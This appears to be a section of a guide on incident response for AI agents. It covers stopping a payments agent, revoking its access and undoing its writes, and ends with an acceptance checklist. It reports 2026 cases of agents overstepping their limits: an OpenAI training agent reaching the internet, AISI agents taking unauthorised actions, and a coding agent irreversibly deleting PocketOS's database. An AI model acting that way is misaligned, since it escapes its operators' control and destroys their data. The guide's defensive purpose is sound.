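In several cases from 2026, organisations published how long they took to respond. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached the internet, which it was not supposed to do. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside service. A staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff shut it down manually roughly 2.5 hours after the alert.

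Kahn notes that OpenAI had announced better security and monitoring for its test environments only a month earlier. The shop should therefore test the stop itself, including what staff do when the automatic stop fails, and repeat the test whenever the stop is changed.

AISI took longer to notice its agents' unauthorised actions but stopped them faster. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. Security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, and the team began its review within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines. The alert came from general monitoring, as AISI had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran. It believes that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. TechTarget mentions that one of three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July went undetected for months.

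Some damage happens too fast for any of this to help. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion took a single call to the hosting company, Railway, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Staff could not have stepped in within nine seconds. A misled Refunds could likewise reach its $5,000 daily ceiling within minutes, so a quick response would mainly prevent another $5,000 loss the next day.

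Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, drew a similar conclusion from AISI's incident. He warned that detection after the fact will not be enough, and that organisations need real-time oversight and clear plans for responding (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

### Revoking access and undoing the damage

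When staff suspect a problem with Refunds, they should first disable its identity at the payment provider and the gateway, then stop the program and hold its queued requests. Stopping the program first could leave a stolen credential working. Revocation may also take time to take effect. If a service accepts any token until it expires, a 15-minute token can keep working for up to 15 minutes, and a gateway's stored permission decisions can cause a similar delay. The shop can measure the delay in a drill by revoking a test identity and sending a request every few seconds until one fails.

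When each service has its own identity, staff can cut off Refunds while Orders and Notices keep working. In the PocketOS case, the agent used a token that covered everything in the customer's account. Such a token grants too much access, and cancelling it also cuts off every other program that relies on it.

The harder job is to undo what the component wrote. Restoring the whole database from last night's backup would also erase today's honest orders, so staff should reverse the component's own changes one at a time:

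1. List everything it wrote since the earliest time it could have been misled.
2. Find the later notes, summaries and decisions that relied on those entries, including ones by other components.
3. Restore the old values where nobody has made an honest change since, and give the remaining cases to a clerk.
4. For actions nobody can reverse, such as a payment or a letter, ask for the money back or send a correction.

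All of this depends on complete records. Muruaga's scheme blocks any action for which the enforcement point can't store evidence, and the shop should likewise block any write to shared data for which it can't store evidence. The record should name each entry's author and sources, the request, and the model version.

Delaying an irreversible action gives staff time to cancel it. When the agent deleted PocketOS's database, Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway (2026) has since added the same 48-hour period to that interface. Railway also recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

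The same call had made the backups look unavailable, which complicated the recovery. Abdelwahab explains that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too, and that it keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The shop's backups should likewise be out of reach of any identity that an agent uses.

A 48-hour delay helps only if someone notices the problem within 48 hours. AISI's agents had been active for up to three days before the alert, so it might have been too late to undo their first actions. The shop could hold refunds above $200 for a day, but it would have to review them during that day, and honest customers would wait longer for their money.

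### Acceptance checklist

A reviewer should ask for the record of each test or drill, with its date and the versions involved, before accepting the system.

- With one component's output replaced, the system carried out only actions that the permission table allows, and honest requests still went through.
- With every component's output replaced at once, the loss stayed within the calculated worst case.
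- A false note in each shared store affected only its owner, and a wrong limits file stopped payments.
- An hour without the model provider caused no lost, duplicate or unapproved payments.
- Every claimed failure rate states the number of different attacks, the number of repeats and whether the testers could adapt.
- Breakers trip on unusual actions as well as errors, and only a person can reset those that trip on actions.
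- Staff have timed a drill from the alert to the agent's last action, with the automatic stop switched off.
- Staff have revoked one component's access and reversed its writes without losing the other components' work.
- The fallback model has passed the same tests as the main one.
- Any change to a model, prompt, permission or shared store triggers the relevant tests again.
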